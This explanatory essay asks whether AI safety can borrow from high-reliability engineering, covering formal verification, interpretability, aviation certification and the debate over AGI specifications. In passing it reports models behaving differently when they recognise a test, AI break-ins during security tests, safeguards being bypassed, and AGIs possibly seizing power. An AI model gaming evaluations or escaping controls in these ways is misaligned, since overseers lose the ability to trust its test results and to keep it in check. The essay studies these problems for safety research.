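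Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has become less worried about AI in general. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). His estimate is about AI without guarantees, so it doesn't suggest that the guarantees are closer.

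The main objection to the framework is that the world model may be wrong. If Shell's engineers at Moerdijk had put their mistaken belief about the catalyst into a world model, a verifier could have proved the restart safe, and the reactor would still have exploded.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least:

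(1 − ε)ⁿ

The probability that 1,000 steps are all safe is at least 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation is easy, but it depends on someone's estimate of ε, and Shell's engineers would presumably have given a very low one.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an agent only needs to understand the plan it has chosen and can correct its mistakes as it goes, whereas a verifier has to model every effect relevant to safety before the action happens.

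Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If the assumption that the catalyst was inert had been written down at Moerdijk, someone would have had a reason to repeat the old tests when the catalyst's composition changed.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity means and how that activity produces an answer. If this work fully succeeded, developers could predict a model's behaviour in new situations, as an engineer uses drawings to predict how a bridge will carry a load.

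According to Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers in 2023 found combinations of neurons in a small network that seemed to stand for recognisable ideas, such as God. By 2025 many of them were disappointed. Different teams found different combinations in the same model, the one for God might respond to any awe-inspiring text, and lie detectors that used these combinations generally did no better than simpler methods.

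In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a Claude Sonnet model that did very well on a test for misbehaviour, apparently because it recognised it as a test. Researchers investigated by steering the model, which means strengthening or weakening one internal pattern and watching how behaviour changes. This simple method worked better than more elaborate ones.

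Understanding of learned systems has since improved. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's responses in one direction, positive or negative) have one main function. Many researchers had believed that neurons mostly responded to a mix of unrelated ideas. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* calls this a solid contribution but rejects the conclusion that interpretability will soon be solved.

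Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not be enough to predict how the whole system will respond. According to Leveson, engineers can study parts separately and add up the results only when the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and don't affect one another through feedback or other indirect routes. Engineers can calculate a machine's weight this way, but they can't predict a language model's answer this way, because it depends on many neurons acting on one another. An agent also reads the results of its own earlier actions, which creates a feedback loop.

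Anthropic's interpretability team, which once aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully, has also shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is the need to investigate incidents such as the break-ins during security tests. These investigations are useful, but they explain behaviour after the fact, as accident investigators did in early aviation.

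Lindsey's team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour. That ability would be much closer to what weapon designers had. Results so far are discouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Developers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from a list of its training data the way a metallurgist can predict an alloy's melting point from its composition. Experiments from May 2026 show how hard such prediction is. *Teaching Claude Why*, from researchers at Anthropic, found that training models on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's principles, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, carried over better, although this material looked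 nothing like the tests. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values because they had earlier been trained on documents about different specifications.

Researchers are trying to fill this gap. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Other tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* recommends them for audits before release, but only as a source of hypotheses for auditors to confirm independently.

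For now, developers rely mostly on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, and says that a central research question is how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar ones. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong failure rate.

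### What certifiers accept

Aviation regulators deal with the prediction problem partly by limiting which systems they will consider. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The model has to stop learning before approval. Its developers must define the conditions in which it will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the model performs well on new data from the same conditions. The agency calls this "learning assurance". In November 2025 it began consulting on a formal regulatory proposal.

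The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and expanding as experience grows, which resembles Downer's account of how regulators came to trust airliners. The roadmap does not give manufacturers criteria to meet.

Makers of aircraft equipment hope that formal proof will help them win approval. Collins Aerospace supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Verifiers try to prove, for example, that the estimate moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. The company considers such checks crucial for showing "the absence of unintended functionalities".

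For industry in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that gives advice rather than requirements, sorts AI technology into three classes:

| Class | What engineers can do |
|---|---|
| I | Apply existing safety standards in full |
| II | Make up for gaps in the standards with additional methods that they can identify |
| III | Neither, because no known set of methods would be enough |

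The report also considers the AI's role, since an AI that makes a safety decision needs far more evidence than one that cannot affect the safety function. The small valve network would probably fall into class I or II. A large language model controlling the same valve would probably fall into class III, but its owner could still use it to write the maintenance schedule.

### Whether general AI can be engineered like a bridge

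Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other professional fields, and that rejecting those practices was a very stupid mistake. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, with specific behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for each area of application.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, disagrees, though less than it first appears. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he imagines as able to do anything a very capable person can:

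1. High-reliability engineering works because engineers know what a product must do, know the conditions it will face, and understand it well enough to predict its performance.
2. Nobody has this knowledge about AGI.
3. The first time AGIs get an opportunity to take power permanently, they have to behave well, because nobody will be able to try again.
4. The practices of high-reliability engineering are the "bare minimum" for making something work the first time in a very new situation.
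5. Developers therefore need an equivalent of these practices for AGI, although nobody knows what it would be.

Byrnes's description of the engineering is persuasive. He stresses that good tests not only pass or fail a product but also produce measurements that engineers compare with their predictions, so that any mismatch reveals something they have overlooked. His colleagues could not test their equipment in the sun's atmosphere, but it worked there the first time. Leveson cites the Space Shuttle's control software, which had very few errors in flight, and attributes such successes to careful work on requirements before design. She dismisses as nonsense the idea that engineers have to build a safety-critical system before they can determine what it should do.

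That idea may be correct for AGI. Byrnes imagines an AGI that starts and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not invented it yet. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it could do things its makers had not thought of. Byrnes and Leveson therefore agree about what safe engineering requires. Leveson concludes that AI should not be used in nuclear command, while Byrnes expects companies to build AGI anyway.

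Byrnes argues that a list of prohibitions isn't an adequate safety specification for an AGI, even though a strong link's designers could specify what it must prevent without knowing the military's war plans. If the AGI follows the list literally, it will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the intent behind the list, "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

Loopholes are a danger even in small systems. The analyst could stop the file-server agent from overwriting the accounts because a server can change a file in only a limited number of ways, but nobody could list all the ways to break the law while running a company.

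Byrnes's claim about the spirit of the rules is too strong. An honest new employee still needs a handbook, because someone can mean well without knowing what the firm counts as medical advice. But long rulebooks create a problem that Achiam's proposal would have to solve. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) tested how AI models judge whether answers break certain rules. In one answer, a chatbot encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old without suggesting that they consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given OpenAI's full specification, which contains the same rule. Every model tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, and the inconsistency was almost always towards leniency. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped.

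The claim that AGI has to work the first time is more controversial. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, since progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Byrnes replies that gradual progress doesn't help, because millions of AGIs out in the world will eventually face choices that no safe test could reproduce.

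Leike and Garriga-Alonso are right about failures that people can recover from. After the 2026 incidents, for example, Anthropic changed the instructions it recommends and how it checks its sandboxes. But this is the fly-fix-fly approach, which cannot prevent the first accident of its kind. If an AGI failure could be irreversible, Byrnes's standard is the appropriate one. Smooth progress so far is some evidence that no single model will suddenly take over, but much weaker evidence about large numbers of capable agents working together for years.

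Several commenters on Byrnes's post proposed more limited goals. One suggested that if 99.9 percent of the AGIs in a data centre behave well, they could keep the rest in check, as reliable institutions do with unreliable people. This would work only if the AGIs failed independently, but copies of one model would tend to fail together. Another commenter recommended STPA, which doesn't require specifying everything the system does.

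A third commenter argued that engineers should make narrow components reliable, for example by making a single response from a language model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. The commenter considered this useful even if it left larger problems unsolved, just as vehicle engineering is useful although it can't address every effect of cars on society. Byrnes compares the proposal to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, where it might be 99.99 percent reliable and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but points out that people have found ways around the safeguards of every language model so far.

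A component escapes this criticism only if engineers can cover all of its possible inputs. Enough trials could support the commenter's figure of 99.99 percent, but an attacker can look for wording that the trials missed. The valve network has only one input, so engineers can verify it at every temperature the thermometer can report. No change in the outside world can then produce an input that the proof doesn't cover. Engineers could write the kind of specification that Achiam wants for this network, with a tolerance for every temperature, but they could not even write down the range of inputs for an AGI that runs a company.
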